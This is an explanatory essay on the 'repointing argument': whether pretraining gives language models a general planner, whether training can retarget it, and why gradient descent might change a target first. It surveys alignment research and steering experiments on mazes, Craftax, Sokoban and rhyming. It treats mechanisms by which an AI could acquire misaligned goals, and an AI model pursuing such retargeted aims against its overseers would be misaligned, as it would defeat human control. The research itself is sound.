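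Experiments on present models can test only the more modest question of how far a trained disposition carries over to new situations. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model partway through its development on documents meant to make it either more aligned or less. The two versions differed on tests that resembled the documents. The gap shrank as the tests became less like the documents, and the versions scored about the same on realistic conversations and agent tasks, where the bad disposition carried over no better than the good one. This result, from one model and one method, counts against expecting a good disposition to spread by itself from one kind of text to everything a model does.

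## Does pretraining build a general planner?

A planner that could only plan chess moves would do little to support the repointing argument, because fine-tuning could not redirect it to repairing programs. Most of the case for a general planner rests on arguments about what prediction requires, not on finding one inside a network.

### Why prediction might require planning

Some text depends on planning that isn't written down, such as a strong player's next move in a chess book or the mention of a muddy boot in chapter two of a detective story. A network that could do the same planning would predict the text better. The average gain may be small because most tokens don't depend on anybody's plan. Suppose one token in a thousand does, and planning raises the probability the network gives that token from 0.1 to 0.5. The loss on that token falls by 1.61, but the average loss falls by only 0.0016.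 In 15 trillion tokens there would be 15 billion such cases, so training would have plenty of chances to find the improvement, although there would be many bigger improvements to make first.

People also plan less than the argument might suggest. Beren Millidge writes in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) that, according to the cognitive science literature, people act almost entirely on learned responses when a task is familiar or they are distracted, and plan when a task is new and hard and they have the energy. A network can therefore predict a great deal of human text by predicting habits. It needs to plan only where the writer planned and no rule of thumb would produce the same words.

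Another argument is that working out responses as problems arise takes less computation than preparing and storing them all in advance. Gillen and Barnett (2024), in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, consider an AI system that could carry out a project on the scale of curing cancer. Such a project runs into obstacles that nobody can list beforehand, and preparing a strategy for each possible obstacle would take a huge amount of computation. If a project can go wrong in 20 independent ways, for instance, there are more than a million combinations of problems. A procedure for working out responses has to be stored only once, and it may also cope with a wholly new kind of obstacle.

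This is a good argument about what a very capable system would need, but a weaker one about pretraining, which only trains a network to predict what people write while they try to cure cancer. Gillen and Barnett's conclusion is also about behaviour. They expect the internals of such a system to be messy, like those of a human brain.

John Wentworth makes the most detailed case for a single reusable procedure in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022). The essay starts with a colleague who, over a couple of years, had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad by Christmas and moderate online debates. The colleague did most of these tasks only once and still did them decently, so people seem to have some general way of finding plans. Wentworth calls this general-purpose search and defines it as a process that takes a goal from a fairly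 broad range and returns a plan that does well on it.

The definition specifies what goes into the process and what comes out, but not what happens in between. Wentworth wrote it partly because other researchers pictured search as listing whole plans and throwing out the bad ones, which people rarely do. Someone planning a trip to the supermarket starts with the tightest constraint, perhaps a free hour in the calendar, then chooses a shop near where they will be at that time and leaves the exact route for later. Wentworth's definition is looser than the definition of search used so far, which involves comparing candidates, but it fits the repointing argument well because that argument depends mainly on a process that accepts different goals.

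Wentworth gives two reasons why training would favour such a process. The first is that when tasks vary a lot, a few general parts take up less room than many specialised ones. The fewer weights a procedure needs, the more the other weights can vary without breaking it, so a larger share of all possible networks contains it and training is more likely to find it. The second is that problems break down into smaller problems, each with its own goal. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, one can first plan a drive from Los Angeles to Sacramento. A planner that accepts any goal can call itself on each smaller problem, so even a system with a single final goal would benefit from having one.

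### Heuristics tied to one goal

Search is too slow to be useful without heuristics to guide it, and heuristics may suit only one goal. If a network's search served the same goal throughout training, gradient descent could build that goal into every heuristic the network learned. The network might then search in some sense, but its planner would be useless for any other goal.

Wentworth answers that good heuristics depend mostly on the environment and much less on the goal. A person with little free time benefits from checking their calendar first, whether they are planning a meeting or a holiday. There are also general methods for making new heuristics, such as solving a problem without some of its constraints and using that solution as a guide to the real one. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which helps in choosing which way to try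 first, wherever the exit is.

The doubt is also weaker for a predictor than for a network that plays one game. Pretraining has a single objective, but the people in the text have many different aims. A shortcut that only helps with predicting a general's battle plans won't help with predicting a diplomat's letters. Still, this variety doesn't guarantee one general planner, because a network with hundreds of billions of weights has room for a separate set of shortcuts for every field that people write about often.

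A sceptic can also accept that a network does some searching but doubt that the searching matters much. Suppose there are $10^{100}$ possible plans for a task and the network compares a million of them. Singling out one plan from all $10^{100}$ takes about 332 bits of information, of which choosing the best of a million supplies about 20. The other 312 or so bits must come from whatever process proposed those million plans. If that process relies on habits specific to particular fields, the planner is only as general as those habits.

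Wentworth argues that good proposals also come from search, because a planner finds them by solving smaller problems. So the disagreement is partly about how often a system faces a new problem whose parts are also new to it. Someone inventing a new kind of engine faces such problems every day, but a predictor of ordinary text probably faces few of them, which favours the sceptic.

### How much planning fits in one pass

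Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, disputes the compactness argument. Short programs can be very inefficient. One of the shortest ways to sort a list is to shuffle it at random until it happens to be in order, which takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten items. Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than computer time. Gradient descent instead selects for making the best use of a fixed amount of computation, which Vendrov pictures as perhaps 50 steps in sequence, each with about 100 million multiplications and additions. Any computation used to compare plans is not available for making a better first guess.

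Vendrov makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as solving randomly generated mazes. Without shortcuts, search is efficient compared with the alternatives, and a preference for simple procedures could be enough for training to produce it.

The unfinished essay *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk* goes further and argues that search is not compact in a neural network. A programmer can write a loop once and have the computer run it as often as necessary, but a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all large language models, uses each weight once per pass. To compare five plans one after another, it would need five copies of the comparison in different layers, and gradient descent would have to learn each one. The essay's author stopped writing after finding a paper that seemed to refute this by showing that transformers had learned to run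 a form of gradient descent within a pass. The author later returned to the original view because the paper's result involved a simplified one-layer transformer trained on very particular problems.

In the comments on Vendrov's essay, Wentworth replied that listing actions and checking their consequences is only the crudest kind of search, and that people spend most of their effort on smaller problems, abstractions and analogies. Vendrov agreed that people check perhaps a few dozen possibilities directly, so he called human reasoning "not very search-like". They disagree partly about what the word "search" means. The repointing argument can use Wentworth's broader meaning, because a procedure that compares very few plans could still accept many different goals.

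But even under a broader definition, breaking a problem into parts, solving them and combining the results still takes sequential steps. Within a pass, a network can compare many candidates in parallel, but its number of layers limits how many times it can use the result of one comparison to choose the next.

A model's passes are partly connected. A comment on *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* (2026) points out that the network can read its own internal results from earlier positions in the text, which hold far more information than the tokens do. If an early layer produces a decision at one word, later layers can use it at all the words that follow. However, information that travels this way only moves up to higher layers, so a chain of thought that never goes through a written token can have no more steps than the network has layers. That leaves room for a few steps of quite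 general planning, but hardly for a long search.

### Imitating the results of planning

A network might also learn to produce the kind of plan that a planner would produce, without doing any planning. Millidge describes this possibility with a distinction between direct and amortised optimisation. A direct optimiser works out a solution when a problem arrives. If $s$ is the situation, $x$ is a possible plan and $U$ measures how good a plan is, it computes

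$$x^* = \arg\max_x \, U(x, s)$$

An amortised optimiser instead learns from many past situations $s_i$ and their good plans $x_i^*$. Training looks for weights $\phi$ that make the network's output $f_\phi(s_i)$ as close as possible to those plans, with $L$ as the penalty for a difference:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \sum_i L\big(f_\phi(s_i),\, x_i^*\big)$$

After that, solving a new problem takes only one use of the network. According to Amos (2022), such methods exploit what similar problems have in common and can be many orders of magnitude faster than solving each problem from scratch. They are called "amortised" because they spread the large amount of computation needed for training over many later uses.

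A direct optimiser contains $U$, so it can be repointed by replacing $U$, and it will immediately plan for the new goal. An amortised network learned from examples that $U$ influenced, but nothing in the network has to correspond to $U$, so there may be nothing to replace. This is less of a problem if the situation includes a description of the goal, as a prompt usually does. The network can then produce plans for many goals and look like a general planner, as long as the goals are similar enough to those in its examples.

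Pretraining is amortised optimisation on human text. The network is trained on what people wrote and learns to produce it, usually without access to the thinking behind it. Millidge gives the example of asking a model for a textbook from the year 2100 that explains how to solve AI alignment. No such book is in the training data, so even a perfect predictor would write what people today imagine the book might contain. Improving a model's predictions would make it imitate those guesses more faithfully without bringing it closer to the solution.

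The most extreme version of this view is *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026), which holds that a model can do a task exactly when it is "sufficiently similar" to ones it saw in training. The essay compares chess with "chmess", which is chess with altered rules. A direct optimiser would search under the new rules, but a network that had learned from chess games would have few good examples to draw on. The theory predicts that a task's rarity hurts models more than it hurts people, which is worth testing. Its explanation of why models succeed is harder to test, because "sufficiently similar" could describe almost any task a model manages to do.

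Amortised training could also produce a direct optimiser inside the network, if solving a problem is the best way to predict its solution. Millidge thinks this is possible but difficult for current networks, because they have a fixed number of layers, but is quite unsure. The best place to look for such an optimiser is a network that learned to copy the results of a search, like the one in the game-playing program AlphaZero, which suggests moves similar to those its search would choose. Vendrov expected, with little confidence, that this network does not search when used alone.

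Later work on a similar network suggests that it at least looks ahead. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues examined the network that suggests moves in the program Leela Chess Zero. In positions with a single best line of play, they could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92 per cent accuracy, and interfering with that information made it choose worse moves. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues found that a network playing Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, forms internal plans that guide its moves. That network learned from reward alone and has internal loops, which transformers lack. Both studies are good evidence that training can produce planning inside a network, but neither network learned from text and each plans only in its own game, so they provide no evidence that the planning is general.

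In the best-known case from a model trained on text, Anthropic researchers traced in 2025 how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. They found that it often represents candidates for the final word before it starts the line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". So the model can represent alternative endings and write towards one of them, but here it planned only one line ahead. The result is not evidence that the same mechanism would plan a journey or a program. Anthropic had also fine-tuned the model, so the experiment can't show that pretraining alone produced even this limited planning.

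### Search in written reasoning

Current models do much of their planning in writing, which avoids the limit on steps in a single pass. Millidge says that prompting a model to reason step by step draws out a very basic form of direct optimisation, similar to how people plan when they concentrate. A reply to *Why the Architecture of LLMs Makes Them Bad at Deep Thinking* argues that written reasoning is probably enough for deep thinking if a model is trained enough in using it.

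Reasoning in writing has its own limit, because each token carries little information. A token from a vocabulary of 250,000 can carry at most about 18 bits, and usually carries less because it is partly predictable. In the comments on *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, one sceptic compares a reasoning model to a row of identical people, each of whom hears what has been said so far, thinks for about a second and adds one word. The sceptic doubts that general-purpose search could work this way, since it needs long calculations on a detailed picture of the world. Others reply that human short-term memory is also small, and that the model can read its earlier internal states as well as its words.

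How much this matters probably depends on the plan. The options for moving house on a small budget fit easily into a page of notes, and people often plan such things on paper. Folding a shirt or getting a sofa up a narrow staircase is much harder to put into words.

Researchers can also train a model to search explicitly in its written reasoning. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of how language-model agents predict the effects of their actions, describes one such method, Dyna-Think. The model writes down the result it expects from each candidate action, then picks the action with the best expected result. This is search even by the narrow definition. The more accurate the model's predictions were, the more often it succeeded at the task. The version that worked best also trained the model on another model's critiques of how its predictions differed from what happened.

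Written search is more general than any of the planning found inside a single forward pass. The goal is stated in the text, and the model can list options, look for problems and try again whether it is planning a wedding or working on a proof. A model that does this well has general-purpose search by Wentworth's definition, which applies whether the candidates are words or patterns of activity.

In the repointing argument, training changes the network so that the planner serves a particular aim whatever the text is about. In written reasoning, however, the aim normally comes from the user's request, and anyone can change it by typing a different request. To give written search a lasting aim, training would have to change which goals the model writes down, or what it counts as a good plan when it compares options. The second change could be hard to see. A model might write that one plan "seems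 cleaner" than another, but the computation behind that judgement would take place inside the network, where nobody can read it directly.

So written search can count as the machinery the argument needs, though its target may be partly in words and partly in unwritten judgements. It is less obvious that this search comes from pretraining, as the argument also requires. Most published text gives the finished plan and leaves out the plans the writer abandoned. Some text shows people thinking, such as worked solutions, laboratory notebooks and forum threads where people troubleshoot a printer together, but it is unclear how much planning ability a predictor can learn from it.

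### Foresight in form only

In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether fine-tuning could bring out such an ability. They fine-tuned small language models to answer questions with a search engine. One version learned from examples of reasoning followed by an action. The other learned from examples that also included a block of foresight before each action, where the model had to describe what it expected to happen, list keywords, assess the plan and state its confidence as a percentage. They then trained both versions further with outcome reward.

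The look-ahead version of their main model, which has about 2 billion weights, used the required format 99.86 per cent of the time. It still scored slightly lower than the ordinary version. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other models, with about 3 and 7 billion weights, and again found little difference. The scores are averages over seven sets of questions:

| Model | Stage | Ordinary examples | Look-ahead examples |
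|---|---|---|---|
| Youtu-LLM-2B | Fine-tuning on examples | 38.2 | 37.4 |
| Youtu-LLM-2B | After outcome reward | 46.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Fine-tuning on examples | 25.8 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | After outcome reward | 40.2 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuning on examples | 45.5 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | After outcome reward | 54.8 | 53.5 |
| Youtu-LLM-2B with foresight in mid-training | Fine-tuning on examples | 39.9 | 41.8 |
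| Youtu-LLM-2B with foresight in mid-training | After outcome reward | 45.2 | 49.1 |

The model's predictions often had little content. When asked who threw the overalls in Mistress Murphy's chowder, a line from an old comic song, the main model wrote that it would run a search and that the results would give a direct answer. It gave its confidence as 100 per cent, then wrote that it wasn't getting the right results. The pattern was similar on competition mathematics, where look-ahead examples raised the average score from 9.3 to 10.0 per cent. After training with outcome reward, the models with and without those examples both scored 28.0 per cent.

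Look-ahead examples helped once the researchers changed the model's mid-training, as the last two rows of the table show. They went back to an earlier version of the 2-billion-weight model and mid-trained it on about 200 billion tokens of records of agents at work. They added foresight blocks to many of the records, so that the model practised predicting how an attempt would continue before it saw the next action. Look-ahead examples then beat ordinary ones by 1.9 points, and by 3.9 points after outcome reward. A further version reached 50.6 after also earning reward when its keywords turned up later in the attempt and when its confidence matched the outcome.

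Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is good at drawing out abilities a model already has and bad at adding new ones. If they are right, ordinary pretraining did not give these models a planner that the look-ahead format could draw out, even though the main model had already trained on its 200 billion tokens of agent records in their original form. That counts against the idea that pretraining builds a general planner, at least for small models. The largest model in the K2-Horizon family has more than 50 times as many weights as the largest one here, and could well have learned more.

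The way the researchers made the examples may explain some of the failure. A much larger model, DeepSeek V3.1, wrote the foresight blocks after reading how each attempt went, with instructions not to reveal specific names. A small model trained on about 13,000 such blocks could easily copy their confident, rather vague tone without learning to foresee anything. But the version with changed mid-training learned from the same kind of examples and did benefit, so the examples can't be the whole explanation. The mid-training blocks also passed on some of the larger model's knowledge of how searches tend to go. Scores rose by 1.7 points even with ordinary examples, so not all of the improvement came from looking ahead.

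Training on outcome reward alone didn't uncover a hidden planner either. Without the examples, the main model scored 23.3 with ordinary mid-training and 23.7 with the foresight version. During this reward training, the model stopped using the search engine and guessed the answers.

Mid-training uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, so the experiment also supports a narrower form of the premise, that prediction can teach a model to look ahead when the training text shows each step of doing so. Ordinary human writing mostly shows the results of planning, which a network can imitate without planning. A record of an agent's reasoning includes the options, the expected results and the corrections, so a network that predicts it well has to produce the steps of the search. Developers now include many such records in mid-training, as K2-Horizon's did. Newer predictors are therefore more likely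 to contain a general planner than those trained only on what people published, and that planner most likely works in writing.

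## Can a planner's target be changed without changing the planner?

Typing a new address into a route-finding program changes the route but not the map or the method of comparing routes. The repointing argument depends on the assumption that training can similarly change a neural network's target without changing its planner. But nobody designs a network's planner, so it may not have a separate part that sets the target, as the address box does.

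### Clean and messy goal-directedness

In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the picture behind most discussion of AI goals, and calls it clean goal-directedness. A "goal slot" holds the aim, and an engine, made up of world knowledge and reasoning skill, pursues whatever the slot contains. If a network has this structure, training can change the aim in the slot, and the whole engine immediately works towards the new one.

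In messy goal-directedness, a mix of habits, impulses and desires, triggered by different situations, produces behavior that looks like the pursuit of a goal. The system's goals, beliefs and skills are not clearly separate. Carlsmith thinks people are somewhere in the middle. They can often do a new task decently from just a description. But they may not want a cookie until they walk past the jar, and a bond trader relies on instincts that would fail in another market. Large language models may well be in the middle too, since they handle almost every subject but have limited computation for each token.

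Carlsmith illustrates the effect of entanglement by imagining two equally intelligent and fit people who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob is a soft-hearted animal rights advocate who wants to donate his wages to animal charities. Fred cares about neither animals nor money, but loves doing the farm's tasks as efficiently as possible. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob pushes the animals into their cages less roughly and his horror distracts him.

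Carlsmith uses Bob and Fred to question whether an AI that only pretended to care about its task would perform as well as one that really did. The comparison also shows why repointing could be difficult. Bob already aims to do the job well, so in a sense he has the new target. He still falls short because his compassion shapes what he notices and how he handles the animals, and he would have to change many of these habits to match Fred. If a network's old target had shaped its habits in the same way, a new target would bring little extra reward until training had also changed many heuristics and patterns of attention.

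The loss in performance depends on the task, though. Bob would probably do the farm's accounts as well as Fred would. Carlsmith points out that spies often work effectively for governments they despise.

### Retargeting a search on purpose

Some proposals for making AI safe depend on the same premise. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), John Wentworth proposes a strategy called "Just Retarget the Search" for researchers who can read a network's internals very well. They would find the network's search process and its concept of the desired target, such as what the user intends, and connect the two directly. This would get the intended goal into the network, but researchers would still have to choose a good goal. Wentworth doubts that the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

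Retargeting a network's search requires that the network contain general-purpose search and have concepts matching the ones people care about. If training can repoint such a planner with a small change, researchers with good enough tools should be able to do it too. Wentworth suggests that a system without retargetable search might not be very dangerous. Carlsmith is less optimistic, because humans can seek power despite being messy.

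Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked in the comments how the strategy would work if some other part of the network decides from moment to moment what to search for. A planner organising a holiday also has to search for flights and hotels, so fixing its target permanently would make it useless. Wentworth replied that only the outermost search should get a fixed target, and that this search should still be able to set smaller problems for itself. Shah accepted that a network could have this structure, but expected real systems to depend much more on habits tuned to their training.

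They also disagreed about people. Shah did not think anyone could easily retarget an adult human, even if they could read and edit the brain. Wentworth thought it would basically work, but that the result would pursue its goal single-mindedly and be quite unlike a normal person, since most people act on stored responses most of the time.

Another commenter pointed to Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with heuristics for judging whether a move is likely to win. If its goal were changed to one about the number of its pawns, the search would still run, but the heuristics would be of little use and the program's table of solved endgames would need recomputing. So a program can keep its goal quite separate from its search procedure and still lose much of its skill when the goal changes. Developers who retargeted an AI by hand might accept that loss for safety. The loss matters more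 in training, because a less skilled planner with a new target may earn less reward than the network did before.

### A test in a survival game

*Searching for Goals* directly tests Wentworth's idea in Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft. Players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters, earning reward for increasingly complex achievements. The author trained a transformer with about 5 million weights to play the game, using a billion steps of reinforcement learning, and hoped that such a varied game would encourage long-range planning that could serve different goals.

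The author first looked for goals in the agent's internal activity with linear probes, which used weighted sums of the network's internal numbers to predict which goal the agent was pursuing. The probes were very accurate, but so were baseline probes given only the agent's raw observations. If the agent has no wood and is standing next to a tree, anyone can guess what it will do next without looking inside it. The probes therefore gave no evidence that the agent represents a goal separately from what it sees.

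The author also tried to switch the agent's goal by adding the directions found by the probes to its activity, but the agent did not pursue other goals. There was no sign of a goal slot, though the agent might still represent its goals in a form that a weighted sum can't pick up.

Changing the weights worked much better. The author fine-tuned copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, each with a different reward, such as one given only for killing cows. A heavy penalty on changes to the weights kept each copy close to the original. The author then ranked the weights by how much they had changed and moved only the most-changed ones into the original agent, whose average score was measured over 1,000 episodes. Moving between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights, or 0.01 to 1 per cent, was enough for the original agent to do as well as the fine-tuned copy. With 1 per cent of the weights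 moved, the agent would craft torches, build bridges across water or hunt cows, depending on which copy the weights came from.

The author concludes that the agent has goal-specific reflexes, which are at least partly retargetable, but no retargetable long-range reasoning. Its behaviour seemed to come from immediate associations. Fine-tuning it to gather coal, for instance, may only have strengthened the heuristics that apply when coal is nearby. The result still looks a lot like repointing, since a tiny change redirects the agent and leaves almost everything else alone.

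The weights also seemed specific to particular goals, and the author found no common set that could hold any goal. Most of the new rewards were for things the agent already earned rewards for in the normal game, and the rest were for actions that helped it explore. The author therefore saw no clear way to give the agent an arbitrary goal with this method, and called the evidence inconclusive on whether the weights contain separate goals.

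A harder test could distinguish planning from reflexes by putting all the cows on the far side of a lake. A planner aimed at cows would build a bridge to reach them, while an agent with stronger cow-hunting reflexes would only attack the cows it met. Without such a test, the small number of weights changed shows only that behaviour is easy to redirect. The penalty also encouraged small changes, so the result doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning would make equally small ones.

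The agent had also learned from reward alone, so it never had to predict people with many different aims. Training on such predictions is the main reason to expect a language model to have a planner that accepts different targets. The author makes a similar point, that agents built on language models may have learned goals about almost anything from text.

### The mouse and the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues had more success editing a network's activity in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). Their network of 3.5 million weights was trained to move a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, which was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was later placed elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

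Its choice depended partly on the layout. Using three distances measured in each maze, the researchers could predict the choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even after they accounted for the length of the route, although it should not affect a planner that only looks for the shortest route.

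About halfway through the network, the activity consists of 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers. In 11 of these grids, high numbers marked the location of the cheese. When the researchers set just one of the 32,768 numbers, in one of these 11 grids, to a high value, the mouse often went to the matching place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 grids worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network probably also tracked the cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

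A commenter on the first write-up of the work objected that the edited numbers might represent the network's belief about where the cheese is, not its motivation to get it. One of the researchers replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the part of the computation that attracts the mouse to a place, normally where the cheese is. On this view, any motivation must eventually break down into simple operations that don't look like motivation.

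The difference between a belief and an aim matters for repointing. A fire brigade given a false address goes to the wrong house but still aims to put out fires. The edited mouse also went somewhere else, perhaps because the edit changed where it believed the cheese was and not its aim of reaching cheese.

The researchers also tried to change how strongly the mouse sought the cheese. They recorded the network's activity with the cheese in the maze and again without it, and called the difference the cheese vector. If $h$ is the network's normal activity at that layer, $v$ is the vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit, the edited activity is

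$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Subtracting the cheese vector ($\alpha = -1$) made the mouse much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it ($\alpha = +1$) made no difference. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the mouse there, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so this edit may also have changed the network's perception more than its goal.

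None of these edits gave the mouse an entirely new kind of goal. Mini and colleagues describe the network's goals as retargetable, but also redundant, distributed and dependent on context. This is closer to Carlsmith's account of messy goal-directedness than to a goal stored in one place.

Neither of these experiments shows that the network plans, but the network that plays Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, does plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers changed its plans over whole episodes by adding vectors to its activity, so that it solved levels in a less efficient way that they had chosen. Its target, getting the boxes onto the marked squares, stayed the same. *Searching for Goals* notes that retargeting is not feasible in that game. The clearest planner of the three therefore plays a game with only one goal, and researchers found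 no sign of a planner that could switch between goals in the game that has many.

Changing the target is much easier when a planner has a separate input for its goal. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) describes planners that predict the result of each possible action and score the action by that result's distance from a goal. When researchers gave these planners a nearby target taken from recorded experience, the planners reached distant goals that they otherwise missed, with no change to their weights. The choice of target still affected how capable the planners were. The paper proves that even a planner with perfect predictions can get stuck if it scores actions by distance from the final goal.

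### Editing plans in language models

Most tests of this kind on language models involve plans only a few words long. In the rhyming study described earlier, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found candidate rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku's activity at the line break. They also injected a word of their own choice in 25 poems, and the line ended with that word 70 per cent of the time, according to *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which tests the result on open models. This is repointing on a very small scale, although the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems.

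*What's the plan?* (2026) extends the test to 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The researchers added a vector to each model's activity at the end of the preceding line, which changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. They found the same with answers to questions. For example, planning to answer "whale" affects whether the model first writes "a" or "an".

The earlier words show whether the model is planning towards the new ending or the edit has just forced a word into the text. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reported more mixed results. Models steered towards a new word often wrote it, but less often wrote the correct article before it. When the article was wrong, the target had changed but the rest of the plan had not fully adjusted.

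Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether models use such plans when nobody is pushing them towards a particular word. They studied three families of open models at more than ten sizes, and in all three they could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. They then replaced this activity with activity from a different text. Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the activity at the line break. The other models kept using the rhyming word from the line above, so changing the plan at the line break had almost no effect on them.

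These results are compatible with the successful steering experiments, because a strong enough vector can make a model follow information it would not normally use. Failed edits are also weak evidence against planning. As *Planning or Improvisation?* points out, a plan could exist in features that the researchers' tools never found.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a longer task. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to move through a text grid to a goal square, one step at a time. They could estimate the goal's location from the model's activity to within two squares on average. They then replaced some of that activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model was in a different position. Replacing it at any one of the three layers they tested never changed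 the model's next move in 456 runs, but replacing it at every layer at once always changed the move.

The researchers conclude that information about the grid is probably spread across layers. Replacing the activity at every layer for the text that describes the grid is nearly the same as showing the model a different grid, so the successful edits don't show that the model stores its goal in a separate place.

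Spread-out information is a bigger problem for Wentworth's strategy than for the repointing argument, because a researcher editing by hand needs to find every place that matters, while gradient descent adjusts all the layers at once. For training, the harder obstacle is entanglement, where the numbers that encode a goal are also used for other computations.

Experiments that steer broader traits give some indication of how common that is. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas (2025) added vectors to a model's activations to bring out 50 kinds of behaviour, including personality traits and impersonations of public figures. Steering worked much better for some kinds than for others. Increasing its strength made a trait more pronounced up to a point, after which the trait faded. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found that this kind of steering can also damage abilities it was not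 meant to change. Even settings chosen to protect some abilities sometimes harmed others.

This looks a little like Bob's trouble on the farm. But adding a vector is a crude way to change a network, and fine-tuning can make more precise adjustments, so the damage is only weak evidence that training could not change a network's goals without harming its abilities.

### The prompt as a target

Prompting is already one quite reliable way to give a language model a new target. At least for written planning, it lets one system serve many goals, which is much more than the Craftax agent could do.

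Prompts also suggest how training might make a target permanent. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) measures an instruction's effect as the difference between a model's activity with and without it. The researchers then trained small additional models to approximate this difference, so that the instruction could be left out. Fine-tuning might do something similar in the weights, so that the model always behaved as if a certain instruction were at the top of the text. The planner would still take targets as usual, and one of them would always be there. However, the paper is about giving responses particular attributes, and an aim that guides weeks of work may be much harder to add this way.

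Successful prompting doesn't show whether the weights already contain a lasting target. A model that follows instructions might have no aim beyond what the current text implies, or it might have a lasting aim of satisfying whoever wrote the prompt. It would behave the same way in most conversations in either case. To tell the difference, researchers need cases where the model does something the prompt gave it no reason to do.

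Arghal and colleagues told a model to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible, and in some grids they placed a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards it. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67.3 per cent of the time. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, its training influenced where it went, regardless of the prompt. But the key looks more like a distraction than a second target, because it did little to stop the model from reaching the goal. In the grids with two equally short routes, the model succeeded in 71.4 per cent of attempts with the key and 75.5 per cent without it. In the other grids with a useless key, it succeeded in 98.9 per cent of attempts.

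## Why would gradient descent change a target before building anything new?

Even if a planner's target were easy to change, training might leave it alone, because training could raise reward in other ways. It could strengthen a habit, make the model predict a more careful character, or slowly build a planner from nothing. Gradient descent follows the slope at the network's current weights, so the third premise is that changing the target raises reward more steeply from those weights than any of these alternatives.

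### The policy gradient

Let $V(\theta)$ be the average reward earned by a model with weights $\theta$. The slope that reinforcement learning follows is called the policy gradient, and Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, give the loss that it comes from. Written as a slope, it is

$$\nabla_\theta V(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,A(x, y)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

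Here $x$ is a task, $y$ is one complete attempt at it, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces that attempt. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tasks and the model's own attempts at them. The advantage, $A(x, y)$, is the attempt's reward minus the model's average reward on the same task, so it is positive for attempts that score above that average. DeepSeek's formula also divides by the standard deviation of those rewards, which changes how much each task counts. The last term has one number for each weight, which measures how much the attempt's log-probability would rise if that weight increased slightly.

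Suppose a model sometimes runs the tests before it tries to repair a program, and succeeds more often when it does. The attempts where it runs the tests first then have a positive advantage, so training adjusts every weight in the direction that makes running them first more likely, including weights that had no part in the successful attempt. The model may have run the tests purely out of habit, but if a stronger connection from its planner would also have led it to run them, training strengthens that connection too, and the planner can gain influence from a success it did not cause.

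### A toy example

A toy example with invented numbers shows why existing machinery has such a head start. A model chooses between two actions, only one of which earns reward. It picks the rewarded action more often the higher that action's score, which is

$$z = g \cdot s + a \cdot b$$

The planner from pretraining has strength $s = 1$. A pointer with weight $g$ would aim it at the rewarded outcome, but $g$ starts at 0, so the planner doesn't affect the choice yet. The other two numbers, $a$ and $b$, represent the halves of a circuit that training hasn't built yet, such as the part of a new planner that proposes plans and the part that judges them. Both start at 0.01.

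The slope of the score with respect to $g$ is $s$, which is 1. The slope with respect to $a$ is $b$, and the slope with respect to $b$ is $a$, so both are 0.01. Each half of the new circuit is nearly useless until the other half exists. Suppose one training step moves every number by 0.1 times its slope. The pointer's weight $g$ rises from 0 to 0.1 and adds 0.1 to the score. The halves of the new circuit rise from 0.01 to 0.011 and add about 0.00002, nearly 5,000 times less. The slope with respect to $s$ is $g$, which is 0, so this step changes the planner's target but not the planner. Training starts to change the planner too on later steps, because $g$ is then above 0.

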